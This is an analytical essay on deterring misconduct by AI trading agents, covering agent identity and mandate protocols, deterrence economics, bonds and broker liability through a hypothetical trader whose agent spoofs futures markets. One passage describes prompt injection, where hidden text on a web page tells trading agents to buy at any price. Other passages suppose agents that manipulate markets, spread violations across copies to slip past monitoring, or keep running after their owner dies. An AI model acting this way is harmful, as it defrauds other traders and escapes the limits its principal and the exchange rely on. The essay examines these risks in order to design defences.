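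Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the open mandate includes the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it. When the agent finds the shoes for $95, the shop signs the details of the sale and the agent signs a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase. The shop then checks that the sale meets the user's conditions, while the company supplying the card details checks the payment. A language model can't do these checks or run the screen on which the user gives consent. Everyone involved has signed documents they can produce in a dispute.

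A shop may accept the signature of an AI company it trusts instead of the user's own, so Ana's problem of who holds the key arises here too. The protocol also leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another for later. To prevent an agent from buying the shoes twice, the protocol forbids it to resubmit an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected. This rule depends on the agent's compliance, but the designers treat the agent as a potential attacker, so card companies would be wise to count the uses of each mandate as well.

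### KYA-OS and its power of attorney

KYA-OS is more general. Keisner and Hobbs explain in *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF* why their company, Vouched, gave it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body. An agent presents its own decentralised identifier, a credential identifying the user, and a credential from the user stating what the agent may do. A service can check all three without having dealt with the agent before. Vouched sells identity checks, so it stands to gain if services start asking for them.

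Keisner and Hobbs compare an agent's proof of authority to a power of attorney, a notarised document that lets someone close a house sale for an absent buyer. The comparison is helpful for the paperwork, but an agent, unlike an attorney, can't be sued or struck off for exceeding its authority, so the document itself has to do more to prevent misuse.

KYA-OS also provides for the user to revoke the authority at any time, but it requires support for revocation only from the second of its three levels. The first level lets organisations start with their existing login systems. A venue that accepts KYA-OS credentials should therefore ask which level they meet.

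The schemes identify different parties:

| Scheme | Provider | Agent | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Yes | Usually only the product | No |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes | Usually only the product | Sometimes, as a returning customer |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Yes | Yes, as a registered agent | Yes, to the card's issuer |
| AP2 | Where the shop relies on the provider's signature | Yes, by its key | By a key, or through the card's issuer |
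| KYA-OS | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, possibly under a pseudonym |

The last column matters most for fining or banning Ana. A venue that wanted to block a faulty product would do better with Web Bot Auth, which is also simpler to adopt. None of these schemes was designed for futures exchanges, but AP2's open and closed mandates would fit quite well. Ana could sign the limits once and her agent could sign each order, if the broker kept the running total.

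### What a valid credential can't settle

An agent can stay within its permissions and still break the law. If Ana allowed 20 contracts in total, her agent could hold two and use orders for the other 18 to spoof on a smaller scale. Every order would pass the broker's checks. Adding "no spoofing" to the rule wouldn't fix this, because the broker's software can't detect the intention behind an order.

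A signature also doesn't establish that the signer had any authority to give. Ana's cousin, for example, might sign for a company after resigning as its director. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current protocols can show an agent had technical authorisation, but not whether anyone validly granted it or who is legally responsible. They propose registering agents as legal objects tied to identified people or firms. In simpler cases, it could be enough for a broker to check that the signer is on the list of people allowed to trade for the company.

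A hijacked agent is a more serious problem, because it keeps its credentials. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A web page about the wheat harvest might contain a sentence, invisible to humans, that instructs any trading agent to buy at any price. Ana's agent would then place a properly signed order. Signing each request stops a thief who has copied a token, but it doesn't help here because the real agent signs the order. The limit of 20 contracts would cap the damage. The signed order would look exactly like one that Ana wanted, so she would need the agent's logs to show otherwise.

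Credentials could also give dishonest principals an excuse. If brokers accept the tokens without enforcing the limits in them, Ana can sign a strict limit, keep running an agent she knows will ignore it, and produce the token when the exchange calls. An exchange should therefore give her credit for a limit only if someone was enforcing it or she had good reason to think so.

Revocation might come too late to help. Suppose Ana notices the strange orders and withdraws her permission. If the broker checks every order with the issuer, it will refuse the next one, but these checks slow down trading and make the broker dependent on the issuer's computers. If the broker checks only the expiry time, the agent can keep trading until the token expires. Even a five-minute token leaves plenty of time for a trick that takes a second or two. The sub-agents' tokens, and any they have passed on, also have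 to stop working. Orders already waiting in the market stay there unless the broker cancels them.

This works only if Ana is willing to be identified. If her cousin signs the delegation token for the second company's agent instead, the exchange will have strong evidence that the cousin authorised the agent, but the token won't show Ana's involvement.

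## When a penalty deters someone who can replace the agent

Ana will use her cousin's name only if it pays. A second company costs money to set up, and the exchange may trace it to her anyway, so she has to weigh the cost and the risk against what the agent earns by spoofing. Economists have studied this kind of decision for more than half a century, and their models let us estimate when a fine or a ban would stop her.

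### The price of breaking a rule

In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) treats crime as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect to end up better off than they would by spending their time and money on something else. He thought offenders had much the same motives as everyone else but had different things to gain and lose.

In the simplest model, an offence earns the offender Y, and the offender pays a fine of f with probability p. On average the offender keeps Y − pf. A 10% chance of a $5,000 fine therefore costs $500 on average, as does a 1% chance of a $50,000 fine. A risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average, would be equally deterred by both. An offender who dislikes risk would be deterred more by the $50,000 fine, and one who likes risk would be deterred more by the likelier $5,000 fine.

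Becker's reasoning implies that if offenders are risk neutral, a government can save money by catching very few of them and fining those few enormous amounts. Catching people is expensive because it takes police and courts, whereas a fine only transfers money. Becker noted one obstacle: judges and juries may be unwilling to convict people if the punishment is very severe.

A more basic obstacle is that people can't pay more than they have. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident. They would treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, since either would take everything they have. A person or firm with too few reachable assets to pay what they owe is judgment-proof. The CME can fine a trader up to $5 million per violation, but if the trader has only $30,000, the other $4,970,000 adds no deterrence.

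An offender whom nobody finds also escapes the full penalty, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that this can affect incentives differently from poverty. If a court finds only half of all offenders, the average penalty falls by half, and doubling the fine restores it. If offenders are too poor to pay the fine, raising it further has no effect. An exchange should therefore know which problem it has before it raises its fines.

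### The condition for a replaceable agent

Suppose a principal runs an agent that breaks an exchange's rules for profit. When the exchange detects a violation, it expels the account, and the principal opens another. The penalty deters this principal if

g < p × (c + V + q × min(F, W))

The letters stand for:

- g, the gain from the violation
- p, the probability that the exchange detects it
- c, the cost of a new identity, such as another account or company
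- V, the value that the principal loses with the old account, such as a good record or lower fees
- q, the link rate, which is the probability that the exchange traces a detected violation to the principal
- F, the fine
- W, the principal's wealth that an exchange or court can reach.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Whenever the exchange detects a violation, the principal loses the old account and has to buy a new identity. With probability q, the principal also pays min(F, W), the smaller of the fine F and everything they have, W.

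The condition assumes a risk-neutral principal who weighs costs against gains. It also assumes that the principal keeps the gain unless the fine recovers it, so F has to include any profits the principal is ordered to return.

Being found could be worse for a principal than this suggests, because they might also lose access to the market under their own name. That would matter a great deal to someone with an honest business there. Prosecutors might also seek a prison sentence, but they would still have to find the principal and prove intent. Shavell points out that prison can deter people who have no money to lose, though it is expensive for society.

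Now suppose that a violation earns $1,000, the exchange detects one in five, a new identity costs $5, the old account is worth nothing and the fine is $20,000. The results depend heavily on the link rate and on the principal's wealth:

| Reachable wealth | Link rate | Expected penalty | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $20,000 | 0% | $1 | No |
| More than $20,000 | 10% | $401 | No |
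| More than $20,000 | 50% | $2,001 | Yes |
| $3,000 | 50% | $301 | No |
| $3,000 | 100% | $601 | No |

In the first row, the exchange bans the account but never finds anyone behind it. The ban costs the principal an average of $1 per violation, while the gain is $1,000. For a ban to deter by itself, the account would have to be worth about $5,000.

If the principal is rich enough to pay the fine, deterrence starts at a link rate of about 25%. An exchange that can't link more than 10% could get the same result by raising its fine to about $50,000. A higher fine wouldn't deter the principal with $3,000, who would carry on even if the exchange traced every violation it detected. To deter that principal, the exchange would have to detect more than a third of all violations and trace every one it detected.

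In some cases the link rate may be close to zero. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that it could be practically impossible to identify one responsible person behind an agent, for instance if many people around the world contributed to its code. They also imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. The condition doesn't apply to that agent, because it has no principal left to deter.

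### What copying changes

A principal with many agents can spread violations over many accounts, which is a Sybil attack on the exchange's monitoring. Suppose the exchange's software flags an account after its twentieth suspicious cancellation. It will flag one account that makes 100 of them, but not ten accounts that make ten each. The principal gains the same amount either way, but the probability of detection is much lower with ten accounts.

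A modest fall in that probability can make the violation profitable. In the example with a 50% link rate and a rich principal, halving the detection rate to 10% lowers the expected penalty to $1,000.50, only 50 cents more than the gain. If the rate falls any further, the expected penalty is less than the gain.

Copying also has a disadvantage for the principal. Copies of one agent are likely to use the same trick in the same way, so an exchange that has recognised the trick once can search for it elsewhere. However, similar trading doesn't prove common ownership.

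If the banned account has little value, a ban also does little harm to someone who can copy the agent. Friedman and Resnick used game theory to study a similar problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, players meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 points and the victim loses 1, while two players who cheat each other get nothing. Everyone can look up the past behaviour recorded under any name.

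If names are permanent, the players can keep everyone honest by refusing to cooperate with anyone who has just cheated. This fails when new names are free, because a cheat can come back as a newcomer. Everyone could instead stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. That more drastic rule works in theory, but one malicious player or one mistake would end cooperation for everybody.

Treating newcomers badly until they have built up a record works reasonably well, because it makes an established name worth keeping. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces much more cooperation. An exchange that does this raises V, but it also treats honest newcomers badly, because it can't distinguish them from banned traders who have come back.

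Copying an agent doesn't reduce the fine for a principal whom the exchange has traced and who can pay. If Ana's hundredth agent spoofs the market, she owes as much as she would for the first. Fines can also add up over many violations, and every extra account is another chance for a mistake that exposes her. If the exchange has caught ten of her accounts, and each has an independent 10% chance of leading to her, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. However, if one cousin fronts for all ten, the chances aren't independent, and the cousin's silence could keep every account from leading to Ana.

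Fines stop deterring further violations once they would take all of a principal's money. If the fine for one violation takes all $3,000 that a principal has, running more agents adds no financial risk. Mass copying is therefore most attractive to people with little to lose, including rich people who have put their money out of reach.

### How long Ana's agent spoofs before anyone stops it

Ana's agent keeps breaking the rules and makes $20,000 a day until the exchange expels its account, so it makes more sense to count everything the account earns before then as one gain. Suppose the exchange eventually catches 90% of such accounts, and a new company costs Ana $2,000. Suppose also that if the exchange traces an account to her, she must return the gains and pay the CME's median fine of $40,000, and has the money to do both.

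| Trading days before expulsion | Gain | Penalty if traced | Link rate needed to deter her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $60,000 | 34% |
| 5 | $100,000 | $140,000 | 78% |
| 10 | $200,000 | $240,000 | 92% |

The required link rate rises so steeply because returning the gains only puts Ana back where she started. The additional $40,000 fine has to offset the times she gets away with it, and it is small compared with $200,000. Without the fine, even an exchange that stopped her after one day and traced every account it caught would not quite deter her.

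The CME would probably fine her more for ten days of spoofing than for one. To deter her at a link rate of 34%, it would need a fine of about $450,000 on top of the returned gains. This is well within its powers, but she might not have the money. Cutting off the account after a day would deter her just as well and wouldn't depend on her wealth. The chief regulatory officer's power to block a trader before a hearing therefore deters as well as protects, provided the exchange notices the spoofing quickly.

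### Do people respond more to the chance of being caught or to the size of the penalty?

In the condition, doubling the fine has almost the same effect as doubling the link rate, as long as the principal can pay. Real offenders don't seem to weigh the two equally. Nagin concludes in *Deterrence*, a review of the research, that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

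Nagin relies mostly on studies of prison. Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden drop in crime among young people in Florida at 18, when they move to the adult courts and face harsher sentences. The drop they found was very small and could easily have been chance. Helland and Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction can mean 25 years or more in prison. They compared people who had two such convictions with people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one. Arrests were about 20% lower in the first group, a rather small effect for such a long sentence.

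In a randomised trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, the threat of even a short jail term made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. The punishment was mild compared with 25 years, but it was likely and would come soon. The CME's practice of denying access to traders who haven't paid is similar in that respect.

Becker would explain the greater effect of certainty by saying that offenders like risk. Nagin suggests instead that people who are arrested can lose their reputation and their friends' respect, whatever sentence follows. A company owner named in a disciplinary notice may suffer a similar loss.

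Nagin means catching a person, so an exchange that detects a violation and bans the account without learning who was behind it has not caught anyone. If it detects 20% of violations and traces 10% of those to a person, a principal has a 2% chance of being caught. If better monitoring software doubled the detection rate, that chance would rise only to 4%.

### Two studies of speeding fines

Studies of speeding are more useful here than studies of prison because the penalties are fines and the records are very good. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) uses data from speed cameras in Ricany, a town near Prague. The cameras recorded every trip that more than a million cars made through the monitored zones, including trips within the speed limit.

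Dušek and Traxler studied drivers who got a ticket if they exceeded the speed limit by about 14 km/h or more, with the fine rising from about $40 to $85 at a higher speed. They compared drivers just below each threshold with drivers just above it, who should be alike in other respects. Getting a ticket cut the share of trips above the speed limit by a third and the chance of another ticket by 70%. The effect was still there two years later. The higher fine made no significant difference on average.

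In Finland, speeding fines depend on income when a driver exceeds the speed limit by more than 20 km/h. These fines have no maximum, and in 2019 the police fined the ice hockey player Rasmus Ristolainen €120,680. *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?* (Kaila, 2026) found no sign that high earners stay just below the threshold to avoid these fines, apparently because drivers don't know the rule or don't think about it.

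Drivers did respond after paying. Those just above the Finnish threshold received fines about €200 larger on average and were 15% less likely to reoffend over the next six months. The effect came mainly from high earners, whose fines rose by about €500, and was no longer statistically significant after a year. This needn't contradict the Czech result, since the Czech fine rose by only $45.

Both studies suggest that people learn more from a penalty they have received than from one in a rulebook. A principal who discovers that the exchange can find them might likewise become more careful. But the authorities can usually find a car's owner from a photograph of its number plate, and the results would surely differ if drivers could get a new plate for $5 after every ticket.

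Dušek and Traxler also found that most ticketed drivers slowed down generally, without working out the exact speed that triggered a ticket. A principal with a hundred cheap agents could find an exchange's penalty threshold by letting each agent go slightly further than the last. The exchange could change the threshold from time to time, but it shouldn't expect penalties to deter the principal as easily as tickets deter drivers.

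### How often manipulators get caught, and how often they offend again

The 20% detection rate in the earlier example may be far too high for market manipulation. *Closing price manipulation and the integrity of stock exchanges*, a thesis, uses prosecuted cases from American and Canadian stock exchanges to estimate how many others there were. It concludes that people manipulate about 1.1% of closing prices, and that for every prosecuted case there are about 300 that nobody detects or prosecutes.

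A prosecution requires a named defendant, so this ratio already combines detection and tracing. If it applied to a $1,000 gain, a fine would have to exceed about $300,000 to deter a risk-neutral trader. The estimate depends on assumptions about undetected cases, and exchanges discipline some traders whom prosecutors don't charge. Spoofing also leaves a different pattern from pushing up a closing price. Even if spoofers were penalized ten times as often as this ratio implies, the fine would have to be about 30 times the gain.

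Comerton-Forde and Putnins (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, estimate that a similar share of prices is manipulated, and find that the size of the regulator's budget strongly affects both manipulation and its detection. This fits Nagin's view that spending on catching people is worthwhile. It also undermines the idea of setting enormous fines to save money on enforcement.

Identifying offenders isn't always enough to prevent further misconduct, as the American market for financial advice shows. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) examined records of all American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those had offended more than once. Half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct. Investment Executive, a trade newspaper, reports from the study that 44% of those who lost their jobs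 found work at another firm within a year, and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again.

These advisers work under their own names, and new employers can look up their records. These figures show that a dismissal loses much of its force when another firm will hire the same person. They don't prove that penalties fail, because people who offend once may be unusually dishonest and might have offended even more often without a penalty. A principal dropped by one broker can look for another, which is probably easier than finding a new job.

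### What happens after online bans

Ford and Strauss (2008) argued that online identities cause trouble because people can throw them away, and that anonymity by itself does much less harm. A banned user can open another account. How many do so depends on what the old account was worth to them and what a new one costs.

Friedman and Resnick retell a 1998 report about a woman who pretended to have an eating disorder in an online support group. After the group found out and chased her away, she turned up in others, including one for survivors of sexual abuse. That group banned her too, and she joined another, where she soon claimed to be dying of AIDS. Because she could easily take a new name, each ban only moved her to another group.

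People behave differently when they have a name worth keeping. Friedman and Resnick also mention a seller on eBay, where buyers and sellers comment on each other. After a mix-up, the seller sent the buyer more than the item had cost and asked him not to leave a negative comment. Single cases like these can't show how often banned users come back, but they fit the condition that a ban hurts more when V is high.

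A principal who runs an agent on a disposable account is in much the same position as the woman in the support groups, and a ban probably achieves as little. A futures account is harder to replace than a user name, because the applicant needs documents and a deposit, but one day of spoofing could earn many times what a new account costs.

### Principals who didn't mean any harm

Many principals won't plan to break any rules. They will start an agent, tell it to make money and forget about it, as Ana did on the first morning. They won't weigh the gain from spoofing against the penalty, because they haven't thought of spoofing. A penalty can still influence how carefully they choose, test and supervise the agent.

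In Shavell's model of this kind of decision, a person can spend x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that causes harm ℓ. The socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)ℓ, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A person who must pay for any accident but whose assets y are smaller than ℓ can lose at most y, so if they are risk-neutral they minimise x + p(x)y. The poorer they are, the less care they take, and below some level of assets they take none.

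The legal rule makes a difference too. Strict liability makes people pay for every accident they cause, whereas a negligence rule makes them pay only if they were careless. Suppose an accident would cause $100,000 of harm and has a 10% chance of happening, and a precaution that costs $4,000 would halve that chance. The precaution is worth taking, since it prevents $5,000 of harm on average. Whether people take it depends on their assets:

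| Assets | Under strict liability | Under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | No | No |
| $50,000 | No | Yes |
| $100,000 | Yes | Yes |

A person with $50,000 who faces strict liability saves only $2,500 on average by taking the precaution, because they still pay if the accident happens anyway. Under negligence, the precaution frees them from all liability, which saves them $5,000 on average. Negligence therefore rewards care more, and this matters most for people who couldn't pay for all the harm.

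This is an argument for the CME's duty to supervise. A small company may take little notice of a rule that attributes every order to it regardless of what it did to prevent trouble. It has a better reason to install alerts and check the agent's trades if doing so protects it from a charge. The exchange would have to say clearly how much supervision is enough, which is difficult for a technology that changes every few months.

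Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that this advantage of negligence can disappear if careless people escape liability by proving that the accident would have happened even if they had taken care. A principal might argue, for instance, that nobody could have stopped a trick that took the agent one second. That argument is much weaker under the CME's rule, which makes failing to supervise an offence in itself.

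Unlike Shavell's accidents, spoofing benefits the person who causes it. Suppose that, in the example with a $1,000 gain, proper monitoring would prevent one violation a month. Suppose also that the exchange can always trace a careless principal, since they usually trade under their own name. If they can pay the full $20,000 fine, each violation brings in $1,000 and costs them $4,001 on average, so they should be willing to spend up to about $3,000 a month on monitoring.

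If they have only $3,000, the average penalty is $601 and each violation leaves them $399 better off. Even free monitoring would then lose them money. Most people wouldn't reason so cynically, but someone who suspects an unpleasant explanation for an agent's excellent results may decide not to look too closely.

All of this assumes that the principal knows there is a risk. If Ana has never heard of spoofing, even a large fine for it can't persuade her to take precautions. Finnish drivers ignored a much simpler rule. When customers connect an agent, exchanges and brokers could tell them that agents sometimes manipulate markets and that the account holder may have to pay. A modest penalty soon after the first violation might also work better than a high maximum penalty that principals don't know about. If principals respond to penalties as drivers did in the speeding studies, many careless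 ones would then fix the problem.

Someone can supervise an agent well and still be wrong to run it at all. Shavell notes that people who can't pay for the harm they might cause tend to take up too many risky activities. Under a negligence rule, even rich people can do this, because they don't pay for accidents that happen despite proper care. A principal who watches ten agents diligently may therefore have little reason to ask whether running only five would be better for the market.

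## Bonds, entry costs and liability for intermediaries

If an exchange can't trace Ana, it can still require a bond from her before she trades, make it expensive for her to return under another name, or penalise a firm that needs to stay in business, such as her broker.

### Taking the money first

A bond is money that a participant deposits in advance and forfeits for breaking a rule. With a bond of B, the condition for deterring someone who can replace the agent becomes

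g < p × (c + V + B + q × min(F, W))

The link rate q doesn't affect B, because the exchange already holds the money and doesn't need to know whose it is. In the earlier example, a violation earned $1,000, the exchange detected one in five, and replacing a $5 identity cost the principal an average of $1 per violation. A $5,000 bond raises that average cost to 0.2 × ($5 + $5,000) = $1,001, just above the gain.

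A bond also works better than a fine against copying. A fine can't take more than the principal owns, but someone who wants a hundred accounts must post a hundred bonds. Bonds still depend on detection, which is harder when violations are spread over many accounts. If the exchange detected only one violation in a hundred, it would need a bond of about $100,000.

The bond must be larger still if the venue confiscates only part of it. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of autonomous agents, assumes that the system detects about 80% of cheating and confiscates a third of the cheat's bond (usually called a "stake" on a blockchain). The bond then has to be about 3.8 times the profit from cheating. If the system detected only 20% of cheating, the bond would have to be about 15 times the profit.

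Sums like these would drive out small traders. Robinhood's figures from this autumn imply that the average agent-managed account holds roughly $1,700, so a $5,000 bond would be about three times that. It would be fairer to tie the bond to the damage an account can do. If the exchange restricts a small account so that a violation could earn at most $50, a bond of $250 is enough.

Even traders who can afford a bond lose the use of the money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that handles other people's money. In each period, the agent can earn an honest fee, or steal what it can and start again with a damaged or new reputation. A good reputation brings in future business, but it also leads clients to entrust the agent with more money that it could steal.

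Suppose, for illustration, that an agent handles $100,000, all of which it could steal. Its honest fee is $5,000, starting again would cost $5,000, and locking up capital costs 2% per period. If the agent considers only the current period, the required stake in the model is about $91,800. That would cost an honest agent more than $1,800 per period, over a third of its fee. The future value of a good reputation would reduce the required stake. But in the model a thief always loses the stake, so the stake would have to be larger in a market with imperfect detection. Gatta and colleagues suggest paying agents a return on their stakes, which seems an easy improvement.

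### Who decides that a bond is forfeited

An exchange that keeps forfeited bonds profits from finding its customers guilty. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) instead proposes holding bonds in escrow and sending forfeited ones to an insurance pool or the injured party. An independent AI overseer would decide whether the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. The paper concedes that people might manipulate AI judges, and it proposes that independent bodies supply these judges. Paying the injured party also gives traders who lost money in fair trades a reason to claim they were cheated.

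Some breaches are much easier to judge than others. In *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a system they built that sorts claims by the evidence available. Suppose an agent deletes too many rows from a customer's database, and the operator has already posted a bond and agreed on a payout formula. The system first tries to restore the data from a backup. If the database company has signed records of what the agent deleted and what the backup recovered, software can calculate the compensation for the data still missing.

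Anyone who thinks a claim is false can challenge it within a limited time by putting up a deposit. Claims with weaker evidence go to human arbitration. The bond doesn't cover harm that nobody can measure or cap in advance, such as a leak of private data.

In a test with simulated database failures, this roughly halved uncompensated harm compared with a system that only checked permissions and restored data. An ordinary escrow account run by one company did equally well. The blockchain version is useful mainly when the parties don't trust any company to hold the money.

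The challenge system works only if people have a reason to challenge false claims. Suppose the claimant and the challenger each deposit $100, the winner takes the loser's deposit, and checking the claim costs the challenger $10. A challenge is then worthwhile if the challenger is more than 55% sure that the claim is false. If checking costs $120, a challenge loses money even when the challenger is certain. Bindschaedler and colleagues admit that small or obscure claims would remain exposed to this problem.

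Spoofing is one of the harder cases, because signed records can show that Ana's agent cancelled 500 contracts but not why. The exchange could freeze the bond immediately and decide after a hearing whether to take it. Lido, a service through which people earn returns on Ethereum, does something similar with the operators who run its computers. Lido's *Penalties* describes a separate delayed penalty for violations that need review. The penalty covers the assessed loss plus a fine, and Lido takes it from the operator's bond.

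Some forfeitures will still be wrong. If an exchange mistakenly takes the $5,000 bond of one honest trader in 200 each year, the average cost is only $25 per honest trader, but the trader who loses $5,000 may not be able to afford a lawyer. Appeals should therefore be cheap. They would also help the exchange, because anyone who wants a bond back has to come forward and explain what the agent was doing, though Ana might give up the money to avoid that.

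### A registry that already takes deposits

Olas, a blockchain network for AI agents, requires a deposit for every running instance of an agent. An owner sets up each agent, which consists of several instances, each run by an operator. According to Olas' *Threat model*, instances can report each other by submitting proof of misbehaviour to the blockchain, which then slashes (confiscates) the offender's deposit. The owner also locks up a deposit equal to the largest one required from any operator, as an incentive to release the operators' deposits when the agent shuts down.

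This makes mass copying expensive, but it wouldn't do much about Ana. Olas counts an instance as malicious if it departs from the code it is supposed to run, so if the agreed code spoofs, an instance that spoofs counts as behaving correctly. Olas also assumes that most instances are honest, and if Ana ran all of them, none would report the others.

Olas' *Manage the life cycle of a service* describes how an owner can terminate an agent and then unbond its instances. An exchange would have to keep the bond for some months after an account closed, or Ana could collect it before anyone had examined her trades.

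Most agents registered on blockchains face nothing like this. Ethereum's ERC-8004 standard allows for validators who check an agent's work and risk their own stake, but it leaves the penalties to whoever builds such a service. Xiong and colleagues found that, as of mid-May, the validation register wasn't yet operating on any of the three blockchains they studied. People could rate agents without putting up any stake.

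### Why honest newcomers have to pay

A bond makes it expensive to take a new name. Friedman and Resnick explain why some such cost is unavoidable when names are free. If everyone in their game treats newcomers well, a player can cheat, change names and cheat again, which earns 2 points a round, twice as much as playing honestly.

Now suppose that established players cheat newcomers, and newcomers have to accept it. Cheating still earns one extra point this round. But if the cheat returns under a new name and meets an established player, she is cheated and loses 1 point, whereas with an honest record she would have earned 1. Cheating gains her 1 point now but leaves her 2 points worse off next round, so it isn't worthwhile unless she expects to leave soon.

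Under this rule, a meeting between a newcomer and an established player produces 1 point in total instead of 2. If a tenth of the players are new and newcomers cooperate with each other, 18% of meetings are of this kind, and the group loses 9% of the points it could have had. Newcomers lose more than the group as a whole, because established players gain. If the rule works, hardly any newcomers are cheats, so almost everyone it harms is honest.

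Feldman and Chuang (2005), in *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms*, call the trick of discarding a bad name whitewashing. They found that it makes otherwise stable cooperative strategies less stable in an evolutionary model. A venue therefore can't simply hope that honest habits will spread. It has to choose how newcomers pay:

| Measure | What a banned principal must do to return | Cost to an honest newcomer |
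|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Pay again | The fee |
| Waiting period | Wait, or use an account opened earlier | Lost time |
| Volume limit that rises with a good record | Build a new record | Small trades at first |
| One credential per person | Borrow somebody else's | An identity check |

A $5,000 entry fee would deter the principal in the earlier example as well as a $5,000 bond does, but honest traders would never get the fee back. Low fees work where cheats have little to gain. The online forum MetaFilter has long charged new members $5, which might well discourage someone who only wants to annoy people but wouldn't deter someone who makes $1,000 from each violation. High fees exclude people who would benefit only a little from joining, which Friedman and Resnick count as a real loss to the community.

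They also dislike slow registration because it wastes time, whereas a fee only transfers money. Agents make slow registration even worse, because software can fill in a forty-page form with almost no effort, so the tedium would mostly deter humans.

Waiting periods have a similar weakness. If new companies had to wait six months before trading, Ana could set up five today and keep four in reserve. She would have to pay for them and find people to put their names to them, but the wait would hardly hinder her, while it would delay an honest trader with a new idea by six months.

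Volume limits seem better because they reduce the gain from a violation and raise the cost of returning. If each new account were limited to 50 contracts in outstanding orders, Ana would need ten accounts to display her 500. The exchange could raise the limit as an account built a good record. But she could have an agent trade honestly for a year and then spoof on a large scale, which is the temptation that Gatta and colleagues describe. The bond should therefore rise with the limit.

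A higher limit could depend on tests of robustness as well as a record of good behaviour. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes setting agents' budgets by tier and demoting agents that fail such tests. It also suggests that agents could deposit computing time as a bond, but leaves the details of enforcement to later work.

A venue can stop many small accounts from adding up to a big one by applying a limit to the whole group. *AgentValve* (2026) does this for payments between agents. Honest agents decide how much capacity to extend to a part of the network, and someone who creates more identities inside that part can't increase the total. A broker could likewise cap all its new customers' agents together, though honest newcomers would then share the allowance with Ana's agents.

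### One credential for each person

Friedman and Resnick favour a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. Each person gets only one for each community, such as a market, and it isn't linked to their real name. If a market bans it, they can't get another there. In outline, a trusted issuer checks who the applicant is, records that they have received their identifier for that market, and signs it without being able to see it. The market can then recognise a banned participant without learning who they are.

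Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each leaves with one online identity. If all the parties take place at the same time, each person can attend only one and so gets only one identity. This meets Douceur's condition that everyone must take the test simultaneously, though futures traders seem unlikely to attend in person.

A credential like this would work well against agents, because Ana can copy software but not herself. It would have to apply to the people behind companies, because otherwise she could get one for each company she set up. She could still use her cousin's credential, and once that was banned, she would need another relative or a paid stand-in. The cost of a new identity in the deterrence condition would then be whatever such people charged. This could be a few hundred dollars, but stand-ins would ask for more once they realised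 a ban would shut them out of the market for life.

A lifetime ban is too harsh for someone whose agent misbehaved once while they were asleep. The issuer could let most bans expire after a few years.

### Penalising a firm that can't disappear

Ana can abandon a company, but her broker can't easily abandon its business. The main argument for making such firms liable is that they can watch what customers do, charge risky ones more and turn away the worst. The firms around an agent can see different things:

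| Firm | What it can see | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | The account holder's name and orders | An account |
| Clearing member | The broker's trades, sometimes without customers' names | The broker's business |
| Payment firm | Where the profits go | A transfer |
| Agent provider | The agent's instructions and who pays for it | Access to the agent |
| Host | Who rents the computer | The computer |

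Suppose a broker had to pay the $20,000 fine whenever the exchange caught one of its customers spoofing and couldn't trace the person behind the account. If the exchange caught one violation in five, each violation would cost the broker $4,000 on average, while the broker might earn $40 in commission on the trades. The broker would then have good reason to ask who really owned a customer's company, or to demand a deposit. This would have much the same effect as a bond, but the exchange wouldn't have to decide how much each customer should deposit.

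The Avalon case shows the appeal of holding intermediaries liable. The SEC always knew which broker had let the men behind the trading into the market, however well they hid. That broker, Lek Securities, eventually settled the SEC's claims against it.

India already makes brokers liable for customers' algorithms, while the CME requires them to act once they are on notice. For agents with digital wallets, Mao and colleagues propose that whoever deploys an agent should prove their identity at the start, and that the company operating the infrastructure should monitor for money laundering. They derive this from international guidance on firms that transfer crypto assets for others. Their proposal suits a platform that runs agents' wallets, but a company that only rents out computers usually can't tell whether a program is trading wheat or editing photographs. Such a company should probably have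 to act only after someone reports a particular customer.

Firms that face liability may refuse far too many people. A broker might earn $100 a year from each small customer who uses an agent. If one in 500 will cost it $60,000 in penalties, the average cost is $120 per customer, and the broker would do better to close all 500 accounts. Limiting liability to brokers that ignored a warning or skipped a reasonable check would largely solve this, because a careful broker could keep the 499 honest customers without expecting to pay penalties for the other one. Brokers should also give people they turn away a reason and a chance to correct mistakes. Both safeguards seem worthwhile, even though they would let some manipulators through.

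Monitoring also costs money, which customers will pay through higher fees. Some of it would duplicate what the exchange already does, so the broker's monitoring is most useful for catching things the exchange can't see, such as a customer giving the account's key to a stranger.

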